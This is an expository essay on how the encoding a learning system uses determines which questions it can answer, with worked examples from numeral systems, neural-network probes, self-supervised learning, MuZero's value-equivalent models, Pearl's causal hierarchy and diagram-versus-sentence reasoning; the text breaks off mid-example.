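# How the choice of representation constrains which questions a learning system can answer

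## What the claim says about representations, questions and readers

A representation is a state that encodes something else. A numeral encodes a number, a score encodes a symphony, and a list of numbers inside a translation program encodes the sentence someone typed. A learning system, which is a program that adjusts itself to data instead of following hand-written rules, can learn about a thing only from its encoding. The claim is that the choice of encoding makes some questions about the thing easy to answer, some hard and some impossible.

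The usual illustration comes from David Marr's *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the first chapter of his book *Vision*, which writes the number thirty-seven in three numeral systems. In decimal it is 37, three tens and seven ones. In binary it is 100101, one thirty-two, one four and one one. In Roman numerals it is XXXVII, three tens, a five and two ones. Each numeral can be converted into the others, but they differ in what a person can see at a glance. A decimal numeral represents a power of ten exactly when it is a 1 followed only by 0s, and the same test identifies powers of two in binary. A reader who sees 4096 in decimal and doesn't already know whether it is a power of two has to halve it twelve times to find out.

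Other questions about thirty-seven divide the three systems differently:

| Question | 37 | 100101 | XXXVII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does five divide it? | The last digit is neither 0 nor 5, so no | Carry out a division | There is an I in it, so no |
| What is ten times it? | Append a 0: 370 | Add two shifted copies: 101110010 | Swap each letter for one worth ten times more: CCCLXX |
| What is its square? | Four one-digit products, then add: 1369 | Add three copies, two of them shifted: 10101011001 | Thirty-six products of letters, then collect: MCCCLXIX |

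Roman numerals do well on two of these and very badly on the square. Marr thought their awkwardness in multiplication was a key reason why Roman culture failed to develop mathematics, though the argument here does not depend on that historical claim. More generally, he argued that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. He added that the choice of algorithm depends on the representation. The schoolroom method of adding column by column and carrying works because each column of a decimal numeral stands for a power of ten, and it has no counterpart for a Roman numeral such as XXXVII. Converting between representations is always possible but takes extra work. Marr observed that general-purpose computers converted decimal input into binary and the results back again, while most pocket calculators did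 their arithmetic in decimal, which required clumsier circuits.

Grosse (2013), in *What is representation learning?*, extended the numerals example to machine learning by asking which mathematical operations make sense on a given representation. If a clustering program sorts customers into numbered groups, the only meaningful operation is checking whether two customers have the same number; group 6 is not twice group 3. If a program places the customers as points on a map, the distances between them are meaningful too. These differences matter because the program that uses the representation next needs particular operations. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs distances, while a decision tree, which splits the data on one coordinate at a time, needs each coordinate to mean something by itself. The same points can therefore suit the classifier but be of little help to the tree.

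### Encoders, questions and readers

An *encoder* is the process that turns an input *x* into a representation *r*, written r = f(x). The *format* of a representation is the way it arranges the information it carries. For example, decimal 37 and binary 100101 carry the same information in different formats. A *question* is a function q(x) whose value someone wants to obtain from *r* alone, such as "Is x odd?", which has the values yes and no.

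A *reader* is anything that computes an answer from a representation, such as a later stage of the same program, a small classifier, a search procedure or a person. A reader *g* answers the question if g(f(x)) = q(x) for the inputs that matter, or for a large enough share of them. A question is *answerable* for a given reader if that reader can do this within its limits of time, data and computing power. Whether a question is answerable therefore depends on the reader as well as the representation.

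The word "representation" has several meanings. Marr called a whole numeral system a "representation" and the string 37 a "description". MIT's course notes *Representation Learning* use the word for the mapping from raw data to a new space. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, applies it to the internal state. This last sense fits neural networks best because experimenters can record and alter the internal state.

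### Inside a neural network

A neural network processes a list of numbers in stages called *layers*. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its *activations*, and a list of them is a vector. The *weights* are the multipliers in the sums. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on some task, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The MIT notes compare the weights to a dictionary and the activations to the result of looking something up in it. Two photographs of one dog may differ in nearly every pixel, but the same weights still produce similar activations for both.

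A language model starts by cutting text into *tokens*, fixed units that are often words or parts of words; MIT's *Transformers* (2024) gives the example of "talked", which may become "talk" and "ed". Each token then receives an *embedding*, a vector that stands for it. (The same term covers vectors that stand for whole documents or images.) From there on, in the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, every position in the text has its own running vector. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it, each layer makes two additions to that vector:

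new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small network within the layer, transforms the information gathered at each position and often retrieves facts. The token "bank" begins with the same embedding in every sentence, but after a few layers its vector depends on whether "river" or "loan" appears nearby. Layers only add to the vector, so all later layers, its readers, receive the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have contributed.

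A format enters such a model at three places: the input encoding, the activations and the weights. People choose the input encoding before the main training begins. The number 1369, for example, may reach the model as a single token or as four. If asked for the third digit, a model that receives four tokens gets that digit as its own token, while a model that receives one must have learned which digits the token contains. Training determines the format of the activations, which last only while the model is working on the input. The weights hold facts learned in training, such as which country Paris is the capital of. These facts persist from one input to the next, but the model can use them only by running, so it may be able to retrieve a fact in response to one prompt but not another.

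A *linear probe*, one of the two main tools researchers use to study activations, is a reader that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer and position, fits the weights to examples with known answers, and tests the probe on fresh inputs. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) did this with small models that add numbers. It trained separate probes for the hundreds, tens and units of the result, using the activations at the equals sign after each of four layers. By the equals sign, a model must already have worked out whatever it needs for its first output token. The paper also tried more powerful probes, and one of them found a pattern that the linear probe did not and that was gone by a later layer. The paper attributes this pattern to the probe doing part of the addition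 itself. A probe's success therefore depends on the probe as well as the activations.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see whether the model's behaviour depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes two common kinds. In patching, the experimenter corrupts activations and then restores some of them. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the activations. If the output changes, the altered activations matter to it, but this does not establish what they do, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When researchers disable some of a model's attention components, later components can partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect combines the role of the disabled components with the response of the rest of the model.

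### Four aspects of use and usability

Probes and interventions test different things, and much confusion about what a network "represents" comes from treating them as the same. Baker and colleagues separate four aspects. An internal state *carries information* about something if it depends on it statistically. The information is *useful* if it bears on the system's goals. For example, the texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for food but becomes useful when the rat looks for a place to climb out. The state has a *usable format* if later processes can access the information. It is *actually used* if it causally affects what happens downstream.

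The retina is a clear example of useful information in an unusable format. Its signals carry information about which object a person is looking at, but no simple weighted sum of them will separate cats from dogs under every angle and light. Later stages of the visual system reformat the signals until a linear reader, which can compute only such sums, can pick out the object. These stages cannot add information about the object that the retina failed to send, but they can increase the amount that a reader of limited power can use. This usable amount has its own mathematical definition.

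Baker and colleagues note, however, that every sighted person's brain contains a reader that can handle that person's retinal signals. The retina might therefore count as representing objects in a usable format for its owner, but not for an eavesdropper with limited computing power. Similarly, an encrypted file represents its contents only to someone who has the key and the means to apply it. Linear readability is a common stand-in for usability, and a reasonable one where the next stage is roughly linear, but it is an assumption about the reader and has to be defended.

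A model can use information that probes recover poorly, and it can hold information in a usable format without using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, in which a token is a patch of the picture. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that covered the objects flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. In the four language models that *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined, a linear method could recover a concept's broader category with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions the method found often had only weak control over the words the model then predicted.

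Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that machine learning researchers use the word "representation" so freely that it no longer picks out anything of theoretical interest. He proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, someone who navigates by a map of Toronto exploits its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but Yetman denies that it represents the ink, because its owner does nothing that depends on the ink.

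A demanding standard makes sense for Yetman's problem, which is whether language models process information in the way that minds are supposed to. It is poorly suited to determining which questions a reader could answer. Sometimes a probe can extract the right answer from a state even though the model doesn't use it. This is one of the cases most worth describing, but a definition that requires use would exclude it. The wider definition, which covers any state that encodes something whether or not anything reads it, includes this case.

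The claim also separates three possible causes of a model's wrong answer about a document, which look the same in the output but need different fixes. The information may be absent from the representation, in which case only a different encoding or another look at the document will help. It may be present but hard to use, in which case more computation, a stronger reader or a better format might help. Or it may be usable but unused, in which case the problem is in the later processing.

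### The argument in four premises

1. *No reader can recover a distinction that the representation has dropped.* If an encoder rounds to the nearest ten, 37 and 42 both become 40, and no amount of work on "40" will show whether the original number was odd. A reader who happens to know that most of the inputs are odd can guess well, but that knowledge comes from somewhere other than the representation.

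2. *Representations with equal information can differ in what a question costs.* Cost here includes the steps of computation, the memory, and the number of examples from which a reader must learn its method. The numerals for thirty-seven differ in the first two; a probe that has to learn from examples brings in the third.

3. *Every real reader is limited.* A network layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each vector, a probe learns from a finite set of labelled examples, and a person gives up after a while.

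4. *Training shapes a representation for its own questions, so it may suit others badly.* One common method, which the MIT notes describe, takes a photograph, makes two copies with different cropping and colours, and trains the network to give both copies nearby vectors. This helps with recognising what is in the picture. It also pushes the network to discard the original colours, which somebody may later want to ask about. The "may" is needed, because features learned for one visual task, such as edges and textures, often serve other tasks too.

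The set of answerable questions depends on both the representation and its reader. For an encoder *f* and a class *G* of readers, it contains every question *q* for which some *g* in *G*, working within its limits, satisfies g(f(x)) = q(x) on the inputs that matter. If the encoder has dropped information needed to answer a question, no improvement in the reader can make that question answerable. If the information remains, its format wouldn't matter to an unlimited reader, which could always convert one format into another. Because readers are limited, the work needed to extract an answer matters, and changing either the format or the reader can add questions to the set or remove them.

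The conclusion would hold without the premise about training, as it does for numerals, which nobody trained. But training gives a reason to expect gaps in particular places. A network may do well on every question like those it was trained on and badly on one that its designers never thought to include, and they couldn't tell this from its score on the training task.

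## Distinctions that a representation has dropped

If an encoder gives two inputs the same representation, no reader can tell them apart afterwards. The first premise rests on this fact, which has an exact form:

*Some reader can compute q(x) from f(x) for every input x if and only if f(x) = f(x′) always implies q(x) = q(x′).*

A reader can answer a question q correctly on every input from the encoder's representation f(x) exactly when any two inputs that the encoder merges have the same answer. To prove this merging criterion, suppose first that some reader g succeeds, so that g(f(x)) = q(x) for every x. If f(x) = f(x′), then q(x) = g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) = q(x′). For the other direction, suppose that merged inputs always have the same answer. For each representation r that can occur, choose any input x with f(x) = r and record q(x) in a table. The choice of x doesn't matter, because all inputs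 with that representation have the same answer. A reader that looks up its answers in this table is right on every input.

The table may be too large for any computer, and filling it in may require answers that nobody has. The criterion covers only whether the representation contains the information, not how hard it would be to extract.

An encoder that records only how often each word occurs gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same counts. "Does the sentence mention a dog?" can be answered from those counts, but "Who bites?" can't. Whether a question can be answered also depends on which inputs can occur. "Man eats apple" and "apple eats man" have the same counts too, but only the first will appear in a collection of newspaper reports, and a reader who knows this can work out from the counts who ate what.

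When inputs with different answers share a representation, a reader can do no better than guess the most common answer for that representation. For example, a representation that drops word order merges "dog bites man" with "man bites dog". If nine in ten of the texts with those three words report a dog biting a man, the best possible reader scores 90% on them. A reader can therefore score high on a test even when the representation has completely lost the distinction.

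Information theory measures the same loss in bits. The mutual information I(Q; R) is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about Q. Let Q be the correct answer, R the representation and A the reader's output. If the reader works from R alone, perhaps with some coin tosses of its own, the *data processing inequality* holds:

I(Q; A) ≤ I(Q; R)

If the two biting sentences are equally likely, the uncertainty about who bit whom is one bit. The word counts carry zero bits about it, and no later computation on the counts alone can add any. For a question that passes the merging criterion, I(Q; R) equals all of the initial uncertainty about Q. The inequality also covers the cases between these extremes, but it no longer applies once the reader goes back to the original sentence or consults another source.

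Two different inputs to a neural network, such as two photographs, almost never produce identical activations. Most distinctions therefore technically survive, even if only in the last decimal places, where rounding and noise can make them impossible to recover in practice. When a trained network drops a distinction, training has often shrunk the difference toward zero without eliminating it.

### What self-supervised training merges

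Word counts omit word order by design. In a trained encoder, the training objective largely determines which distinctions are lost. This is unusually easy to see in self-supervised learning, which trains on data without human labels. According to *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), most current self-supervised methods for images work like the one in the MIT notes, training the network to give matching representations to altered copies of the same picture.

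Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, worked out what such training would achieve if it succeeded perfectly. They group images into classes, with two images in the same class if they should count as the same under the chosen alterations, and M(x) is the number assigned to x's class. They call a task invariant if its labels never differ within a class. Every invariant task can then be written as q(x) = c(M(x)) for some function c, which is the merging criterion with M as the encoder. If the alterations include recolouring, so that a red car and a blue car of the same shape are in one class, M(x) can still be used to answer "Is it a car?" but not "Is it red?"

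Their main theorem describes the ideal encoder for linear probes. By "ideal" they mean that a perfect linear probe exists for every invariant task, and that probes fitted to a small sample do as well as possible in the worst case. An encoder is ideal in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

- a linear probe can read M(x) from the representation;
- equivalent inputs get the same representation;
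- the representations span at least C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes.

The least obvious condition is that the representation needs enough dimensions for a linear probe to separate the classes. Suppose four classes, cats, dogs, oranges and lemons, are each represented by one corner of a square. If cats and lemons are at opposite corners, no straight line separates them from dogs and oranges, so a linear probe fails on any task that groups the classes that way. In three dimensions, the four points can form a triangular pyramid, and a plane can then split them into any two groups. A probe that could compute any function wouldn't need the extra dimensions, since a single number is enough to store the class.

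Merging has a benefit, which explains why anyone does it. With an ideal encoder, one labelled example settles the answer for its whole class. Dubois and colleagues show that the worst-case expected error after n labelled examples is

(1 − 1/C)ⁿ

With 100 examples, this comes to about 90% for 1,000 classes, 37% for 100 classes and less than 0.003% for 10. They conclude that the alterations should be as strong as possible while leaving the labels unchanged. That is good advice for designers who know which labels people will want, but the same alterations remove the information needed to answer questions about differences within a class, and adding labelled examples does not restore it.

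Real networks fall well short of the ideal and lose less information than it implies. *SEIS* (2026) compared image classifiers trained with and without geometrically altered copies of the pictures. It scored their layers for invariance, meaning that the representation stays the same when the picture changes, and for equivariance, meaning that it changes in a regular way, which preserves the geometric information. With altered copies, invariance in the deepest layer rose from about 0.28 to 0.41, and equivariance rose from about 0.45 to 0.62. Training on altered pictures is evidently not enough to make a network discard information about the alterations. These networks learned to name objects, and ordinary classification training does not directly reward identical vectors for two copies of a picture.

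When the objective rewards identical vectors, researchers have started to add terms that protect the information that would otherwise be lost. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) trains for invariance and equivariance together, because some later tasks depend on the properties that the alterations change. *Soft Equivariance Regularization* keeps the usual objective on the final embedding and adds an equivariance term at an intermediate layer. A reader might then recover a picture's orientation from the intermediate layer but not from the final vector, so a claim that the network has dropped this information has to specify the layer. If the final vector depends on the picture only through the intermediate layer, the data processing inequality implies that the vector cannot contain more information about orientation than that layer does.

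### Models that only need to predict value

In one line of reinforcement learning work, researchers chose the list of questions explicitly. An agent takes actions in an environment and receives rewards. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and the *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there under a given policy, with later rewards counting for less. Some agents learn a model of the environment, which predicts the reward and the next state for each action, and plan by trying out actions in the model.

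Predicting the next state in full can be wasteful, since planning may need only a few facts about it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this thought into a definition. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. One step of evaluation computes, for each state s,

T(s) = expected value of [r(s, A) + γ·v(S′)]

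where A is the action that π picks, r the reward, S′ the next state and γ a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same T(s) for every policy and function in those sets, in every state. The sets act as a list of questions, and models that agree on the whole list count as interchangeable.

A longer list leaves fewer acceptable models. If it contains every policy and every function, only the true model remains, assuming the learner can express it. Grimm and colleagues also show that, for S states and A actions with known rewards, m independent policies and k independent functions leave a set of models with at most S(SA − mk) dimensions. The transition table of an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free numbers. With four policies, five functions leave up to 200 dimensions open,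 and ten functions leave none.

When a representation is built to answer a fixed set of questions, details that don't affect those answers can be wrong or missing. Suppose a delivery robot learns a model that predicts only delivery times. The model may treat a wet corridor and a dry one as the same if both take a minute to cross. If the robot's owner later wants it to avoid wet floors, the model has no record of which floors are wet.

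DeepMind's MuZero, which reached state-of-the-art results on Atari games and superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, learns a model of roughly this type. It encodes the current position as a vector. A learned function takes that vector and an action and computes the next vector and a predicted reward, while other functions predict a value and a suggested policy from each vector. Training compares these predictions with real rewards and with targets from the program's own search, and never requires the model to reconstruct the screen or board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that reducing a simplified version of this training loss also reduces an upper bound on the model's departure from value equivalence.

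The connection doesn't guarantee that the trained model achieves this. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three games were deterministic, so the researchers could compute the true reward of any sequence of actions and compare it with the model's prediction. When the actions followed the agent's own policy, predictions one or a few steps ahead had errors close to zero. The errors grew with the number of steps, up to the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) used in training.

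He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Errors were larger for less likely sequences in all three games and throughout training. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies the agent learned later. This is a problem for planning, which is meant to find policies better than the current one.

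Planning suffered as a result. MuZero normally guides its search with the suggested policy. He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. With the learned model, this unguided search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the game's true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the suggested policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but never in Breakout. The guidance apparently keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

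These results fit the premise that training shapes a representation for the questions it is trained on better than they fit the premise about dropped distinctions. The internal vector may have lost the information needed to predict the results of unusual actions. It may equally have kept that information, and the function that computes the next vector may have extrapolated badly because it was trained little on those actions. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they measured predicted rewards, which would be wrong either way. Some of the error is also ordinary inaccuracy, since errors grew with distance even on the agent's own policy. He and colleagues suggest that a loss that also requires reconstructing observations might generalise better when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

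### Two mechanisms with one distribution

A representation can lose all the information needed to answer a causal question. Suppose a mechanism is represented only by the pattern of data that someone would collect by watching it. If two variables, X and Y, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and always agree, that pattern is the same whether X is a coin toss that Y copies or Y is a coin toss that X copies.

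| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that both are 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that both are 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two mechanisms have the same joint distribution, so an encoder that keeps only this distribution merges them. But they differ in what happens when someone sets X by hand, so by the merging criterion, no reader can compute the effect of setting X from the distribution. More observations would not help, because they would only confirm that X and Y agree.

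Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, generalised the example by sorting questions into three layers, which they credit to the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what an observer would see, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. They use an invented drug to show how much the first two can differ. Doctors give it mainly to patients with hypertension, who all have a natural resistance to the disease. Treated patients with this resistance always survive, while the drug kills everyone else who takes it. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. If everybody took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would.

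Experiments can also leave questions open. A drug might have no effect on anybody in one population, but save half the patients and kill the other half in another. If half of all patients survive with or without the drug, a randomised trial gives the same result in both populations. The trial therefore can't show whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it, because that patient would have died anyway in the first population but lived in the second.

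By the *causal hierarchy theorem*, such gaps are the normal case. The theorem concerns structural causal models, in which each observed variable is a function of other observed variables and of background factors that follow a probability distribution. A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one, relative to a given model, if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher. Bareinboim and colleagues group models that agree on all three layers and represent each group as a point in a space of finitely many dimensions. The set of points where any collapse occurs has zero volume, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over that space has probability zero of being in the set.

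The theorem assumes finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops, but it allows hidden common causes. The qualifier "almost never" is needed only for the step from experiments to counterfactuals, which collapses for some models, including the one above in which Y copies X. The step from observations to interventions never collapses, because for every model there is another with the same observational distribution and different effects. When a step does not collapse, some questions at the higher layer remain open, but others may still have answers. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a counterpart that measures size by topology instead of volume. In that version too, substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a negligible set of models.

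"Without assumptions" is the important qualification, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. In the drug example, suppose an analyst knows that doctors decide by looking at hypertension and at nothing else that affects survival. The analyst can then split the same records by hypertension. All treated patients with hypertension survived, and about 1.6% of treated patients without it did. Hypertension affects 23.75% of the population, so the survival rate if everyone took the drug is

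0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 ≈ 0.25

which is correct. The missing distinction came from knowledge about the doctors, and the records alone could not have supplied it.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats a language model as the causal system under study and finds that, in this special case, the three layers take the same form, at least for questions that condition only on the root variable, which nothing else in the system influences. This does not conflict with the theorem, because the analyst already knows which way causation runs in a program.

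### Text that describes experiments

Pearl concluded from the hierarchy that systems which only fit observed data stay at the bottom layer, however sophisticated their objective. Language models seem to be a clear example, because they learn most of what they know by predicting text, without acting on anything. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) raised the strongest objection to this inference in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They point out that experimental data in a scientific paper do not become observational when someone reads the paper instead of running the experiment. Text contains reports of interventions and their outcomes, along with explanations of both.

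The objection is right about what a representation of text can contain. If X causes Y, nobody could truthfully write "we set X to 1 and Y stayed at 0", but if Y causes X, experimenters would write it about half the time. The two worlds would therefore produce different texts even though X and Y have the same joint distribution in both, and a model that learns only correlations among sentences can still tell them apart. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires knowledge from the interventional layer, because the texts provide some.

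To support the argument, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent purely by imitation, on recordings of an expert who worked with five linked variables. The expert first intervened on each variable to find out what it affected, then chose the best action to raise a target variable. In the training systems, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the test systems, E depended strongly on D, and the agent had to discover this through its own interventions. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched simpler rules or rules based on correlations. The agent had learned a method for finding causes from passive training, but further tests showed that it still had to intervene in each new system, rather than only watch, to learn how the variables were linked.

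Explanations could also help agents distinguish properties that always occurred together in the training data. In another task, the rewarded object was always the odd one out in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not learn from rewards alone which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape went on to choose by shape when the odd one out was no longer the same object for all three properties, and the same held for colour and texture. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could transfer an experimental strategy to a property that had never been the right one in its four worked examples, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. All the causal systems studied were small and had no causal loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

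*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes the objection more precise. It argues that scientific prose contains many claims about interventions, such as the claim that clamping one variable breaks a spurious correlation between two others. A language model learns the regularities of such prose, which track real causes because the writers understood those causes. Critics call such models "causal parrots" that recite causal facts from their training data. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) responds by testing a different skill, with more than 200,000 problems about whether a causal conclusion follows from correlations. A conclusion counts as valid only if it holds under every mechanism that fits the stated correlations, so checking it means checking whether the correlations have merged mechanisms with different causal relations. For the question of what information is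 available, reciting is enough, because a model that repeats the result of a good experiment still supplies that result.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that correct causal assumptions do not guarantee correct answers about interventions or counterfactuals when the observational distribution is wrong. In the drug example, an analyst who knows how doctors decide but believes that half the population has hypertension would calculate about 51% survival if everyone took the drug and 50% if no one did, and would miss the harm. Text may state clearly that one thing causes another but rarely mention how common either is.

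Two studies of randomised trials stay within this limit by using language models to predict outcomes while still basing the causal conclusion on random assignment. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a model's general knowledge yields informative predictions of participants' outcomes, which can make an estimate more precise. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) cautions that such predictions can be imprecise and biased, and includes a correction in its method.

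A model may also hold evidence from experiments and fail to use it. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers, with 25.7 million parameters, on artificial worlds in which a hidden common cause could link X and Y. In the 50 test worlds, X and Y correlated negatively although raising X raised Y. Each prompt contained four records and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. The training recipe was the same throughout, and only the type of record differed:

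| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations and two experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experiments on X | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The poor result with observations alone is roughly what we would expect from the merging criterion. Four passive records don't determine the direction of the effect, and training can add only a guess about which worlds are common. In a related test, Xun varied the share of interventional examples in training from none to all, and the share of correct directions ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 with no trend.

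The mixed prompts are more informative because their two experiments do carry evidence about direction. When Xun deleted the observations from these prompts, the same trained model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. When Xun kept the observations and doubled the number of experiments, it got 4 of 8 right. The samples are small, but they suggest that the model could use the experimental records and that the observations interfered. Chance in the records explains little of the 19 reversals, because even a model that used four experiments perfectly would reverse only about 9% of worlds under Xun's averaging procedure. The contrast persisted at 0.93 billion parameters, with reversals in 31.8% of worlds for mixed prompts and 6% for experiments alone, though the larger models responded much more weakly overall. All these models are tiny by current standards and were trained only on artificial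 records, so the rates don't carry over to commercial systems. The results do show that a model can give a wrong causal answer even when its prompt contains the evidence for the right one.

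## Equal information at unequal cost

A representation can keep every distinction and still make some questions hard to answer. Marr's numerals for thirty-seven were a mild case. A less familiar code for whole numbers has a stronger effect, because it makes some normally laborious questions trivial, and vice versa.

Take the numbers from 0 to 104 and represent each by its remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7. Thirty-seven becomes (1, 2, 2) and fifty-two becomes (1, 2, 3). No two of these 105 numbers have the same three remainders, so the code passes the merging criterion for every question about them. To add two numbers, a reader adds the remainders position by position, subtracting 3, 5 or 7 wherever a sum gets too big:

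(1, 2, 2) + (1, 2, 3) = (2, 4, 5)

This is 89, the correct sum. Nothing carries from one position to the next, so three people could do the three small sums at the same time. Multiplication works the same way as long as the result stays below 105. A number is divisible by 7 exactly when its last remainder is 0.

Finding the larger of the two numbers takes more work in the remainder code than in decimal, where comparing the first digits is enough. No position in the remainder code counts for more than another: (0, 0, 6) is 90, (1, 0, 0) is 70 and (2, 0, 0) is only 35. The reader has to reconstruct each number, for instance by computing 70a + 21b + 15c from the remainders a, b and c and then subtracting 105 until the result is below 105. For (1, 2, 2) this gives 142 and then 37; for (1, 2, 3) it gives 157 and then 52. Checking whether a number is odd takes the same work, while in decimal it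 only requires looking at the last digit.

A reader with room for a table of 105 entries could skip the arithmetic, but a table becomes impractical with more divisors. With the fourteen primes from 3 to 47, the code covers about 3 × 10¹⁷ numbers. The table would need an entry for each one, and the formula would need arithmetic on numbers with eighteen or more digits. Adding two numbers in the code would still take only fourteen small sums.

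### The same problem in sentences and in a diagram

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, supplied the standard terms for this difference. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. Decimal numerals and remainders are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

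Their main example is a physics problem. A weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end helps to hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C also helps to hold up the second weight. Nothing moves, and the ropes and pulleys are weightless. The problem is to find how much heavier the second weight is than the first.

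Most people pick up a pencil at this point. If the first weight is 1, the first rope pulls with 1 on each side of pulley A, so the second rope carries 2. The second rope pulls with 2 on each side of pulley C, so pulley C lifts with 4. The second weight is 1 + 4 = 5.

Larkin and Simon worked through this solution for two versions of a simulated problem solver. Both versions took the same seven steps and used the same four rules of physics. One version stored the problem as a list of statements, such as "this weight hangs from that rope", and had to search the list for whatever the next rule needed. It checked 138 items over the seven steps. The first step alone took 25 checks, because the rule applies only if no other rope holds the weight, and the solver had to go through the entire list to confirm that none did.

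The other version stored the same facts by location, as a diagram does. When it attended to a location, it had access to all the facts stored there. It could then move to a neighbouring location, with never more than two to choose from. It could make a false start at three of the steps, but each failed immediately.

In a second example, from geometry, most of the work was in recognising the relevant objects. The problem describes two parallel lines crossed by two others and asks for a proof that two triangles are congruent, but it never says which segments and angles make up the triangles. A program working from the sentences needed 41 steps to derive such objects and only five to do the geometry. Larkin and Simon assumed that someone looking at a drawing gets the results of those 41 steps with almost no effort. This assumption about human vision is plausible, but the simulation did not test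 it.

Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, objects that such comparisons always measure a diagram together with one way of using it. A suitable table could guide the pulley solver from each part to its neighbours just as well, and an expert may see pairs of equal angles in a drawing where a beginner sees only lines. Larkin and Simon concede much of this, saying that physics students who lack rules for drawing inferences from diagrams will find diagrams largely useless. The objection is right, which is why this report defines "answerable" relative to a reader. The count of 138 checks still holds for the particular reader that made them.

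### What a logical format makes cheap

Computer scientists look at how the work grows with the size of the representation, because counting steps for one solver on one problem doesn't show much about formats in general. Waszek gives the example of a university that shelves its paper files by student number. Finding a file from a number takes about as long with ten thousand students as with ten, but finding one from a name may mean going through every file. An alphabetical index would change that pattern in a way that faster archivists would not, but someone has to store and update it.

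Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, made this kind of comparison for more than a dozen ways of writing logical formulas. A formula combines yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the hosts of a party have invited twenty couples and want at least one member of each couple to come. If A₁ and B₁ stand for the attendance of the first couple, and so on, their rule is

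(A₁ or B₁) and (A₂ or B₂) and … and (A₂₀ or B₂₀)

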